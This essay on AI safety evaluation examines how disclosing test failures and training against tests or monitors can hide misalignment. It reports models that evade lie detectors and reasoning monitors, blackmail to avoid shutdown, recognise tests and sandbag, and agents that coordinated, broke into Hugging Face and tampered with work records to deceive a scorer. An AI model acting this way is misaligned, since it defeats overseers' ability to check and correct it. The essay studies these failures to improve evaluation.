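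The false gains disappeared when a new agent, without access to the items, tried to reproduce each model from a short description of how the first agent had built it. This check caught all 38 cases of overfitting and wrongly flagged six of the other 64. An evaluator could use a similar check if a developer's improvement seemed suspiciously large, but repeating the training of a large AI system would be far more expensive.

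### What disclosing a failure costs

A red-team report usually includes the attacks that worked, because the developer needs them to reproduce the failures. Suppose a system mishandles 10% of harmful requests, and a test of 1,000 such requests finds 100 failures. The evaluator sends those 100 requests to the developer, who blocks only those requests. The system now passes the whole test but still mishandles about 10% of new harmful requests.

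Leaving out the 100 disclosed items doesn't solve the problem, because the system passed the other 900 the first time and will pass them again. Retesting on those 900 can show whether the repair broke something that used to work, but not how often the system now fails.

A developer who understood the failures might have reduced the true failure rate to 1%. The retest would give the same perfect score in both cases, so the disclosed items no longer help measure how often the system fails. Similarly, a detector of misalignment may become less informative once a developer trains the system to satisfy it.

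To measure the effect of the repair, the evaluator needs items that the developer did not use to make it. The evaluator can set half the items aside at random before the first test and disclose failures only from the other half. Using 500 items instead of 1,000 raises the possible error in a single system's score from 4.3 points to 6.1. The reserved half also serves this purpose only until the evaluator starts revealing its results, which is one argument for private benchmarks that draw new items at random.

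How much value a test loses when its results are revealed depends on how easily the evaluator can replace what was disclosed. An automated attacker such as GPT‑Red can generate many new attacks, so revealing some of them does little harm to the test. Attacks that took experts days to devise are harder to replace. New attacks from the same source may also be too similar to the old ones to show how a repaired system would handle unfamiliar attacks.

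## Choosing a model by a test and training it on the test

When an AI system fails a safety test, its developer can discard it and train others until one passes, or keep training the same one until it passes. The fifth premise is that a pass is as strong evidence of safety in the second case as in the first. Red-teaming cycles depend on this premise because developers usually fix a model that fails instead of discarding it.

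### Throwing away the failures

The researcher Matt MacDermott argues that a test for misalignment is good for choosing between AI systems but bad for training them. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a survey of the debate, summarises the example behind his view. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.) A developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned AI system, one with the objectives its makers intended, but 90% of the systems these ideas produce are misaligned. The developer also has a test that correctly classifies 90% of aligned systems and 90% of misaligned ones.

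Suppose the developer picks ideas at random, trains 1,000 candidates and tests them all:

| Result | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 | 820 |

If the developer discards the 820 that failed, half of the remaining systems are aligned, compared with 10% of the original candidates.

Now suppose the developer penalizes systems during training for failing the test, and that the test is easy to get around, so that every misaligned system that fails closely resembles a misaligned one that passes. Training makes small adjustments that improve the score, and the smallest adjustment that lets a system pass is probably one that gets around the test. Every system then passes, and only about 10% are aligned, the same share as without the test. MacDermott considers this result likely but not certain, because it depends on the path that training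 takes.

MacDermott compares the methods to two ways of giving a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops people in the street, asks them to translate a phrase and pays the first person who can. That person probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the phrase, so the first person to read it looks up the translation and collects the money.

### Repairing the failures

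The developer gets a share of 10% if training hides every fault and cures none. Real repairs presumably hide some faults and cure others. The invented numbers below extend MacDermott's example to show how much the result depends on the proportion of each.

The developer keeps the 180 systems that passed and trains the other 820 until they pass too. Training makes 20% of the misaligned systems aligned, while the rest learn to pass but remain misaligned. The ten aligned systems that failed by mistake stay aligned.

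| How the system passed | Aligned | Misaligned | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first attempt | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| After repair | 172 | 648 | 21% |
| Either way | 262 | 738 | 26% |

All 1,000 systems now pass, but passing after repair is less than half as good a sign of alignment as passing at the first attempt. If we know only that a system passed, we should put the chance that it is aligned at 26%. Knowing whether the developer repaired it would improve that estimate.

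If repair aligns a share c of the misaligned systems that failed, the number of aligned systems is 100 + 810c. For half of the 1,000 to be aligned, c must be 400/810, or about 49%. If c is lower, discarding the failures would have given the developer a more trustworthy set of systems.

A fault can be hidden without deceit. The developer in the earlier example who blocked only the 100 disclosed requests hid a fault in this sense. Volkswagen hid one on purpose, and a system that recognises tests could do the same.

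Repair still has a practical advantage. A developer that discards failures must train between five and six candidates on average to get one that passes, and training a leading model is extremely expensive. Suppose the developer can afford only one. With discarding, there is an 82% chance of having nothing to release, a 9% chance of releasing an aligned system and a 9% chance of releasing a misaligned one. With repair, the developer always has a system to release, with a 26% chance that it is aligned and a 74% chance that it is misaligned. Repair therefore nearly triples the chance of releasing an aligned system, but makes releasing a misaligned one about eight times as likely. A company that expects to lose its customers if it releases nothing will favor repair more than the public should.

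A second test that the developer has not trained on can recover much of what repair loses. Suppose it is also 90% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original test. If all 1,000 systems take it, 236 aligned and 74 misaligned systems pass, so 76% of those that pass are aligned. This assumes that the second test catches hidden faults as easily as others, but a repair that hides a fault from one test may also hide it from similar tests.

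| Share of hidden faults the second test catches | Aligned systems that pass | Misaligned systems that pass | Share aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 236 | 74 | 76% |
| 50% | 236 | 333 | 41% |
| None | 236 | 657 | 26% |

In the worst case, the second test adds nothing, even though it is as accurate as before on systems nobody has repaired. An evaluator who measured its accuracy on those systems would greatly overestimate its value in that case.

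### When discarding is not enough

MacDermott accepts that discarding systems that fail a test achieves little if aligned systems are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of candidates are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, about 2% of the systems that pass are aligned. Using several weak tests can help if their errors are unrelated. Five such tests would raise the share to about 24%, but the developer would have to discard far more candidates.

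The example also assumes that each idea has its own separate 10% chance of working. But the same researchers, with the same understanding of the problem, probably thought of most of the ideas, so they are likely to succeed or fail together. Suppose it is equally likely that alignment is fairly easy and 20% of candidates are aligned, or that it is hard and none are. The average is still 10%. But a developer who keeps trying until something passes will eventually get a pass in the hard case too, and that system will be misaligned. The chance that the first system to pass is aligned is then about 35%, rather than the 50% it would be if the chances were independent. Each failure is also evidence that the developer is in the hard case, so a pass that follows many failures is less likely to come from an aligned system.

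Developers normally use earlier scores to decide what to try next rather than picking ideas at random, and this brings back some of the error from reusing a test.

### When a test is worth training on

Some tests may do more good in training than they would do if the developer saved them for the end. Bayes' rule shows what has to be true for this to happen:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned system passes ÷ chance that a misaligned system passes).

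In MacDermott's example, the odds that a system is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and an aligned system is nine times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, so the odds after a pass are even. If training makes every system pass, the fraction in brackets falls from 9 to 1, and passing no longer helps tell aligned systems from misaligned ones. But training may raise the odds before the test. If it raises them more than ninefold, the developer is better off training on the test, even though the final result is uninformative.

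That is most plausible early in training. A weak model may not be able to get around a test, and its objectives may still be changing, so pressure to pass could push it towards the intended ones. The same pressure on a finished, highly capable model might only teach it which behaviours to hide.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a broader case for training on such tests from Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of models. He argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. Developers already train on people's ratings of a model's answers, and Nanda sees no fundamental reason not to train on measurements of its internal workings too. Those measurements might show whether a model did the right thing for the right reason, which its answers alone may not show.

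Bronson Schoen replied that what matters is having a detector that wasn't used in training. A developer who trains on a model's behaviour can still check its reasoning, and then its internal workings. A developer who trains on the internal workings until nothing looks wrong may have taught the model to disguise them. Nanda answered that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that breaking one doesn't necessarily break the others. If a developer trains against a fixed detector, a new detector built afterwards may still work. Nanda was more worried about rebuilding the detector repeatedly during training, because the model might end up with internals that no detector of that kind could read.

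The survey concludes that developers should probably train on some of their measures and hold others back. This is sensible, but it leaves open which measures to hold back and how often training will conceal a fault. The experiments give some idea of what that depends on.

### Training with a lie detector

For *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) at FAR.AI assembled about 65,000 examples that offer a choice between honesty and concealment. Each has background information, a question, a true answer and a false one. In one, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident, and the false one is that everything has been normal.

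Cundy and Gleave trained their lie detector on 5% of the examples, then used it to help label the rest. The detector examined the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. To their simulated reviewers, an undetected lie was worth 2 points, a true answer 1 point and a detected lie −1. The model could therefore earn the most points by telling lies that the detector would miss.

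They then trained language models in two ways. In the trial-and-error method, the model wrote several answers to each question, and training reinforced the ones that an automatic scorer rated highest. In the other method, the model learned only from the fixed pairs of answers in the collection. Three of the resulting models show the pattern:

| Training method | Share of lies the detector caught | Share of the trained model's answers that were lies |
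|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 95% | 8% |
| Trial and error | 57% | 93% |
| Fixed pairs | 82% | 15% |

When models were trained by trial and error, dishonesty rose abruptly. They lied more than 85% of the time once the detector caught fewer than about 70 to 75% of lies. When they were trained on fixed pairs, dishonesty rose gradually and stayed below 25% with realistic detectors.

Cundy and Gleave attribute this difference to exploration. A model that writes several answers of its own gets direct feedback on which wording the detector misses, while a model that sees one fixed pair per question gets much less information. The second model lied about as often as the labels favoured lies, so it may have stayed mostly honest because it never learned how to evade the detector. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that enough attempts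 against a screen can even produce training data that evades it by looking harmless but makes another model misaligned.

The outcome also depended on how far training could move the model from where it started. Developers often penalize this movement, mainly to stop a model from producing gibberish that happens to score well. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Under one of the weakest penalties, the model began every answer with the same cautious phrase ("Initial reports suggest") and then gave a vague approximation. When the detector caught about 90% of lies, the strength of the penalty mattered much less.

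In the model that lied 93% of the time, almost every answer scored below the detector's alarm threshold, so a developer who checked only whether the alarm went off would have missed most of the lies. But many answers scored well above typical honest answers. An evaluator could have caught many of the lies by lowering the threshold, though this would also have caused more false alarms.

These thresholds probably won't carry over to leading systems. Cundy and Gleave tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on one dataset, and all the models had already had some training in honesty. They found no clear effect of size within that range. Detectors tend to be more accurate on larger models, but larger models may learn to evade them from fewer examples. Developers also often use weaker penalties when they train models to reason. A more accurate automatic scorer generally led to more lying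 at the same level of detection.

The experiment also deliberately rewarded undetected lies, whereas an engineer who repairs a jailbreak doesn't normally reward the system for keeping it. But a similar incentive arises whenever users give higher ratings to an assistant that glosses over its mistakes, and a repair then has to overcome the reward as well as the original fault.

### Training on written reasoning

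A model's written reasoning is useful to evaluators because it may reveal an intention that the final answer does not. If a developer penalises reasoning that reveals misbehaviour, the model may stop misbehaving, or it may continue and leave the misbehaviour out of its written reasoning.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found the second result. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes, they trained a model on programming tasks and penalized it when a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning, such as making the tests pass without writing code that worked. The model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. Josh Levy pointed out that the monitor could see the reasoning but not the model's actions. The model could avoid the penalty by changing what it wrote about its plans, which may have been easier than solving the problem honestly. Baker and colleagues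 had restricted the monitor this way to isolate the effect of pressure on reasoning.

An Anthropic experiment from the same year, *Training fails to elicit subtle reasoning in current language models*, supports Levy's point. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide malicious weaknesses in code. When trained against a single monitor that saw the finished code but not the reasoning, the model used its reasoning to design subtler weaknesses. When trained against a single monitor that read both, it used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the weakness was harmless. Evading both monitors was evidently much harder than evading either one. When both were used in training, the model could no longer use reasoning to improve its success rate without alerting the monitor that read it.

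FAR.AI's *The Obfuscation Atlas* studies training against a deception detector in a more realistic programming setting, where models learned to cheat by writing the expected test results directly into their code. Some models' internal activity changed so that the detector no longer reacted, while others openly justified the cheating in their answers. Strong penalties, both for triggering the detector and for moving away from the original model, produced honest models.

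Kaufmann and colleagues offer a way to predict which result will occur. They divide the reward into a part that depends on the model's output and a part that depends on its reasoning. The two parts conflict when the first rewards a behaviour and the second penalises reasoning that reveals it. In their experiments, conflicting rewards made reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour. They predicted that unrelated rewards would have no effect and that rewards pointing the same way would help. Their account also fits the lie-detector experiments, in which undetected lies received the highest reward. Before training on a disclosed failure, a developer could usefully check whether anything else in training rewards the behaviour.

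Developers have also accidentally put training pressure on models' written reasoning. In 2026, OpenAI discovered that some AI graders used in training had access to the reasoning of the models they were scoring. Anthropic had made the same mistake in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

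OpenAI looked for damage and found none. Showing graders the models' reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores they gave, and a general measure of how much the reasoning revealed stayed fairly constant. In OpenAI's experiments, similar or greater pressure mostly failed to change the reasoning. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had caused.

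The rest of the concern is about rare behaviour. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT‑5.4 Thinking's training episodes. If the model's reasoning mentioned a desire for power in one in a thousand of those, and the grader marked it down, the model might learn to leave out such remarks without otherwise changing, and a general measure would hardly change. The reviewer put the chance of this sort of suppression at perhaps 3%. However, training runs at leading companies are so large that even this tiny fraction of episodes could exceed the amount of training in most published experiments. OpenAI's reassuring tests also looked at other properties of the reasoning, which may change more slowly or more quickly than these rare remarks do.

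### Repairing the cause or the symptom

Training directly on a disclosed failure is only one way to repair it, and Anthropic has compared several ways of removing the same fault. In 2025 it reported that models across the industry sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when Anthropic tried to train this behavior out of Claude Sonnet 4.

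The first training set contained about 10,000 responses in which an AI system behaved well in scenarios generated to resemble the test. Training on it lowered the model's average failure rate across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this material lowered it to about 1%.

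Training on scenarios like the test almost eliminated misbehaviour on those tests but did not reduce it on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such repairs risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained partly on scenarios like these, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had this training. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

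Another set of training material was quite unlike the test. In it, a user with an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the model gave a careful answer based on Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have. The model never faced a dilemma of its own. This material reduced failures on the test as much as the largest set of test-like scenarios did, with about one twenty-eighth of the text. It also produced the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote them to fit those values more closely, the failure rate was 19%.

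This is good evidence that a developer can learn from a failure without training on the test that revealed it. Because the advice was so different from the test, a pass afterwards was more informative than a pass after training on near-copies. The researchers had used scores on the test to compare many sets of training material, so it was not completely held out.

More recent work has also found repairs that improve behavior on a separate test. In August 2026, Anthropic reported on AI agents that devised training methods to correct ten alignment failures, including deception and excessive flattery. The model repaired with the best method also behaved more safely in Petri, an audit that tests models in multi-turn conversations. But Anthropic cautioned that audits like Petri only approximate real-world behavior, and that it had not tested whether the improvement would last through extensive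 further training on other tasks.

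## AI systems that recognise tests and respond to how they are scored

The sixth premise is that the system does not adapt to being tested. A model that recognises a test can still behave as it would in ordinary use, but the results are misleading if recognising the test changes its behaviour. A model may also try to work out how the evaluator scores the test and aim for a high score, and interim disclosure could give it the information it needs.

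Models already recognise many tests. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested, and quoted it telling safety researchers, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) cites work by Needham and colleagues in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83 at telling tests from real use. Given a random example of each, it would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

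How much this matters depends on how many tests a model recognises, and which ones. Take the earlier coding assistant, which was as likely to be misaligned as sound and, if misaligned, would write insecure code on 1% of 1,000 tests. Suppose a misaligned assistant recognises a random share of the tests and always writes secure code on those:

| Share of tests recognised | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
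|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 20% | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

Recognising a random fifth of the 1,000 tests hardly helps the assistant, because it can still be caught on the other 800. But recognition may not be random. The assistant would write insecure code on only about ten of the tests, so it would pass if it recognised just those ten.

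### Awareness that grew without safety tests

In March 2026 OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", which is when a model reasons about how someone outside the scenario will score or monitor its behaviour. The study followed OpenAI's o3 model through a period of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and an automatic grader rewards the good ones. This training was meant only to make o3 more capable and came before any safety training.

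OpenAI gave alignment tests to checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. The share of cases in which the model's reasoning mentioned being in an alignment test rose from 2% early on to 20.6% by the end, although none of the training tasks were alignment tests. Its reasoning never mentioned alignment tests during capability tests, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both kinds of test.

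A likely cause of this increase in metagaming is reinforcement learning itself, which rewards a model for anticipating its grader. Training on disclosed safety failures can't explain the increase, because there was no such training. Longer reasoning doesn't explain it either, since in one test metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. But o3 may have read about alignment tests earlier, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to use what it had read.

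Metagaming had little effect on how often the model misbehaved. In one test, the model answers a questionnaire in private and then must give a copy to a safety board, which will refuse it upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. The model's reasoning mentioned oversight more often as training went on, but the model misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. In another test, which puts the model under pressure to falsify records, the last checkpoint showed metagaming in its reasoning in 54.9% of cases but misbehaved in 95.2%. A model can recognise a test and still misjudge what the grader rewards. OpenAI points out that it might conclude, for example, that the grader rewards following even harmful instructions.

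By the time OpenAI released o3, after safety training, metagaming on the falsification test had fallen to 2.7% and misbehaviour to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become more honest or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. On a different test, where the model could deliberately score badly, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%.

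OpenAI ran that last test in two versions, telling the model in one that a high score would block its deployment and in the other that a low score would. Signs of evaluation awareness increased substantially during training only in the first version, where the model had a reason to score badly. The versions differed only in what OpenAI said it would do with the score, so this is fairly direct evidence that disclosing the consequences of a test can affect how a model approaches it.

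### Whether recognising a test changes behaviour

The 2025 anti-scheming study provides better evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to stop models from taking covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. They used deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written principles before it acts. Covert actions became less common, but Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about this and related work, that some of the training also at least doubled evaluation awareness.

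The improvement could therefore mean either that the models had become more honest or that they had become better at noticing when someone was checking. To separate these explanations, Schoen and colleagues edited the models' reasoning. When they deleted passages that mentioned a test and let the model continue, covert actions became more common. Covert actions became less common when they inserted such passages, taken from other transcripts, into reasoning that had not mentioned a test.

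So recognition explained only some of the good behaviour. Hobbhahn suggests that several considerations may influence a model at once, or that deleting what it wrote about a test doesn't remove everything it has inferred. In the second case, the experiment could understate the effect of awareness.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave a similar result by a different method. As Hobbhahn describes, researchers suppressed patterns in the model's internal activity associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. The increase in misbehaviour could also have happened because the change made the model less wary of suspicious requests in general, which weakens the evidence that the model had behaved better because it recognised tests.

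Both experiments test whether awareness changes behaviour, not whether disclosure causes awareness. Awareness did increase during the anti-scheming training, which resembled a repair, even though the researchers had removed training examples that mentioned tests. But o3's awareness had also increased during training unrelated to safety, so the content of the repair may not have caused the increase.

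### Telling a model what its grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing disclosure in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They changed what models believed about their graders and measured the effect on behaviour. A model that aims to satisfy its developer behaves the same as one that aims to satisfy its grader when developer and grader have the same preferences, so the researchers made those preferences differ.

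Stating the grader's preference in the prompt was unreliable, because a capable model might treat the statement as a trap. In one example, GPT‑5.5 treated it as a trap and wrote the code that users would prefer. Højmark and colleagues instead trained two copies of each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty; the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so that the models would have no behaviour to imitate.

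Højmark and colleagues compared an early and a late checkpoint from o3's capability training. The models took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish a programming task only by breaking that promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
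| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one. The same pattern appeared in the test involving falsified records.

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint had broken its promise at about the 87% rate shown in the table. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty therefore made it behave far better. An evaluator who announced that honesty would be scored might see a similar improvement and think the problem was fixed, but the model would have little reason to stay honest once it believed that the scoring had changed.

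Before testing honesty, Højmark and colleagues used the same method on harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against one another in pairs. During training, the models increasingly sided with the grader against each of the others. The models' preferences changed much less when the conflict didn't involve the grader. The trend was strong on some programming tests and uncertain on others.

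The researchers also tried the method on models they had trained, each to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but did poorly with a model trained to please users. They also tested models that others had trained to cheat on tests. For one choice of programming style, the documents about the grader changed the behaviour of the original gpt-oss-120b by 33 percentage points and that of the version trained to cheat by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the change was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version trained to cheat. Training a model on tests it can cheat may therefore make it more responsive to what it later learns about scoring.

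Of the studies described here, this one best isolates the effect of information about scoring, because the two copies of each model differed only in what the documents had taught them. Its setup differed from ordinary disclosure, though. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words) of documents written to instil a false belief, whereas a real evaluation report would be a tiny part of a model's training data. The documents also described what a grader would reward rather than which tests a model had failed, and the o3 checkpoints had not yet had safety training.

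Researchers could test this directly by repairing two copies of a model with the same amount of training, but including an evaluator's actual results in the training of only one. They would then need to compare the copies on new tests and in conditions close to real use.

### How results reach a system

Information about tests can reach a model through published research. OpenAI found that a late checkpoint of o3 used the word "Redwood", apparently after the safety organisation Redwood Research, in connection with deception, testing and alignment. Across five tests, it used the word more often than "OpenAI". Hobbhahn says this checkpoint also often claimed to remember seeing similar tasks. Papers and reports in its training data could explain both habits, but nobody has traced either habit to particular documents, and some of the memories may be false.

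Models with internet access can also look up answers during a test. NIST describes how Scale AI, a company that tests models, caught some models doing this with benchmark questions. Blocking Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered their performance by about 15%. The evaluators changed only the models' access to the site, so material found there probably did cause part of the higher score. But this was a test of ability, and a model that looks up answers has not necessarily recognised a safety test.

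In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's systems. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked, not to steal answers.

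Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way. They soon found another way to produce answers that would have passed, but they had read the published paper on the benchmark and concluded that a scorer would also check how they had obtained their answers. The agents went to great lengths to deceive this scorer, although OpenAI was not running that check. At least a fifth of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own work.

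This is an example of a published description of a test influencing the systems that took it. It doesn't show how much the paper contributed, because there was no comparison group of agents that hadn't read it. The impossible tasks and the agents' ability to communicate also mattered. METR had to rely heavily on AI models to analyse the transcripts, and those models made errors. Publishing less might not have helped, because uncertainty about the scorer gave the agents a reason to investigate it.

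Training on failures is the most direct way for test results to affect a model's behaviour. OpenAI warns that developers turn misbehaviour they catch in real use into new tests and work to improve models' scores on them. If a model misbehaves only when it correctly believes nobody is monitoring it, developers will catch it less often, so this process may leave the habit in place or even favour it.

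According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company responded to the July incident by building a test to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT‑5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT‑6 Astra did so in none. This result is hard to interpret, because GPT‑6 Astra may have learned to respect limits or to recognise this kind of test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists evaluation awareness as a limitation of its alignment results and adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

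### More realistic tests

If models recognise tests because the tests look artificial, better tests should reduce the problem. Hobbhahn says that building a good test now includes a phase of convincing the model that it is not being tested. Besides being realistic, the test has to fit the model's beliefs about the world, some of which are mistaken. One of OpenAI's o4-mini models rejected a scenario about a successor called o4 or o5 because it was convinced that the next model had to be GPT‑5, so the testers had to rewrite the scenario.

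Hobbhahn draws on experience and gives no measurements, but OpenAI has some indirect evidence that realism could help. In samples of real use, reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of OpenAI staff's conversations with the coding agent Codex and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's responses. These rates come from different models, so they can't be compared precisely with the rates in alignment tests, but they are hundreds or thousands of times lower. Something about the tests seems to prompt reasoning about oversight more often than ordinary work does.

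Evaluators can therefore build tests from ordinary work. OpenAI ran GPT‑6 Astra through a simulation based on more than 54,000 Codex tasks from its staff, and its monitors flagged about half as much serious misbehaviour as with GPT‑5.6 Sol. This result is more reassuring than the perfect score on the test inspired by the July incident, because the tasks gave the model less reason to suspect that its honesty or restraint was being tested.

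A model that doesn't mention a test may still have recognised it. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that, in about 5% of sampled training episodes, the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 showed signs that it was aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned. Making a test more realistic might stop a model from recognising it, or might only make the model less likely to write that it has.

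The overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reproduced in Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT‑6.2 Astra shows more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT‑6 Astra and is better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz concludes that, unless OpenAI changes course, it is safe to assume that future Astra models will always recognise when they are being tested. That goes beyond the evidence, since a model can show more signs of awareness on some tests without recognising all of them. But evaluators would be unwise to rely on GPT‑6.2 Astra's reasoning to identify which tests it has recognised.

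### The comparison with emissions tests

Ferrara argues that AI systems can contain "defeat devices", the legal term for components like Volkswagen's emissions software. In Ferrara's definition, an AI system has a defeat device if it meets three conditions:

- Some property of the input is more common in tests than in real use, or less common.
- The system behaves differently depending on that property, and neither the system nor its operator discloses this.
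- As a result, the system does better on the test's stated criterion than it does in real use.

A model that openly refuses a request because the request looks like an attack doesn't meet the definition, since the model has disclosed its reason. A device can meet the definition even if nobody installed it on purpose. Ferrara calls a device "engineered" if someone installed it deliberately and "emergent" if it arose from training.

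The comparison works well for some engineered cases. In April 2025, Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to the public ranking LMArena, where it briefly came second, but released a different version to the public. Meta made the switch, so the model did not have to detect a test. The comparison fits the anti-scheming study less well. That study showed that models recognised tests and that this affected their behaviour, but its edits to the models' reasoning did not measure how differently they behaved in real use.

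The definition also covers systems that don't respond to tests at all. Suppose a model handles 99% of harmful requests safely in English but only 90% in other languages. If 90% of the test requests are in English, it will score 98.1%. If only half of real requests are, it will handle 94.5% of them safely. This meets all three conditions: the model's behaviour depends on language, which differs between the test and real use; nobody has disclosed this; and the score is too high. Yet the model is simply worse at some languages. Ferrara means to exclude accidental differences between tests and real use, on the grounds that no property of the input causes the change in behaviour, but in this example the language of the request does.

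The evaluator can fix the language problem by testing in more languages, even if the model knows about the change, but adding more tests of the same kind will not help with a model that responds to being tested. To tell the two problems apart, researchers have to change what the model believes about the test and keep everything else the same, as Højmark and colleagues tried to do.

Emissions law holds manufacturers strictly liable for defeat devices, so regulators need not prove intent. Ferrara regards this as an advantage of using the term for AI. A developer liable for emergent devices would have a strong reason to look for them. But so broad a definition could also make it liable for a model that was merely weaker in some languages than its test results suggested.

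The Volkswagen case came to light after researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on the road. Ferrara proposes testing AI in a similar way, by changing one feature of the input at a time, such as the apparent identity of the user or signs of monitoring, and looking for sudden changes in behaviour. However, real use is harder to measure for AI than for cars. The same instruments can measure exhaust in a laboratory and on a road, but a developer reviewing an AI system's work has to find rare failures that may not look like failures. A model that predicts its developer will monitor real use may also behave there as it does in a test, and misbehave only where it predicts no monitoring.

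## How much to reveal, to whom and when

Each disclosure helps the developer repair the system but makes the next test less informative. The evaluator chooses who receives the results, how detailed they are, when they arrive, how many rounds there are and which tests stay secret. An evaluator can be generous with one of these and strict with another, for example by sending full transcripts of some failures and nothing about the rest.

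### Five choices

Engineers need results to make repairs, while executives and board members need them to decide whether to release the system. If the evaluator reports the results of a sealed test to the board but not to the engineers, the board has a measurement that nobody could tune the system to. This separation may be hard to maintain, because engineers can guess that the system failed when the board postpones its release.

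Results also reach the system itself if engineers train it on the transcripts. The evaluator could ask the developer to record which transcripts it used for training, then keep those and anything similar out of later tests.

The level of detail matters to both sides:

| What the developer receives | What the developer can do with it | What the test loses |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | Decide whether to keep working | Very little each time |
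| A score | Compare versions of the system | More, because lucky changes look like improvements |
| The type of failure | Look for a cause and write new examples | Some surprise, because the developer knows where to look |
| A full transcript | Reproduce the failure and check the repair | That item and close variants of it |

Describing the type of failure is often a good compromise. An evaluator might report that a safeguard misses harmful requests when users spread them over several messages, without sharing the messages themselves. The engineers then have to write their own examples, so they are probably more likely to fix the general weakness than to block particular requests. But some failures are so odd that nobody could reproduce them from a description.

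Developers have time for a thorough repair if they get results early, but the tested system will change before release. Testing closer to release avoids this problem but leaves little time for fixes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught problems like the break-in at Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator may therefore need early tests to guide repairs and a sealed test after the last repair.

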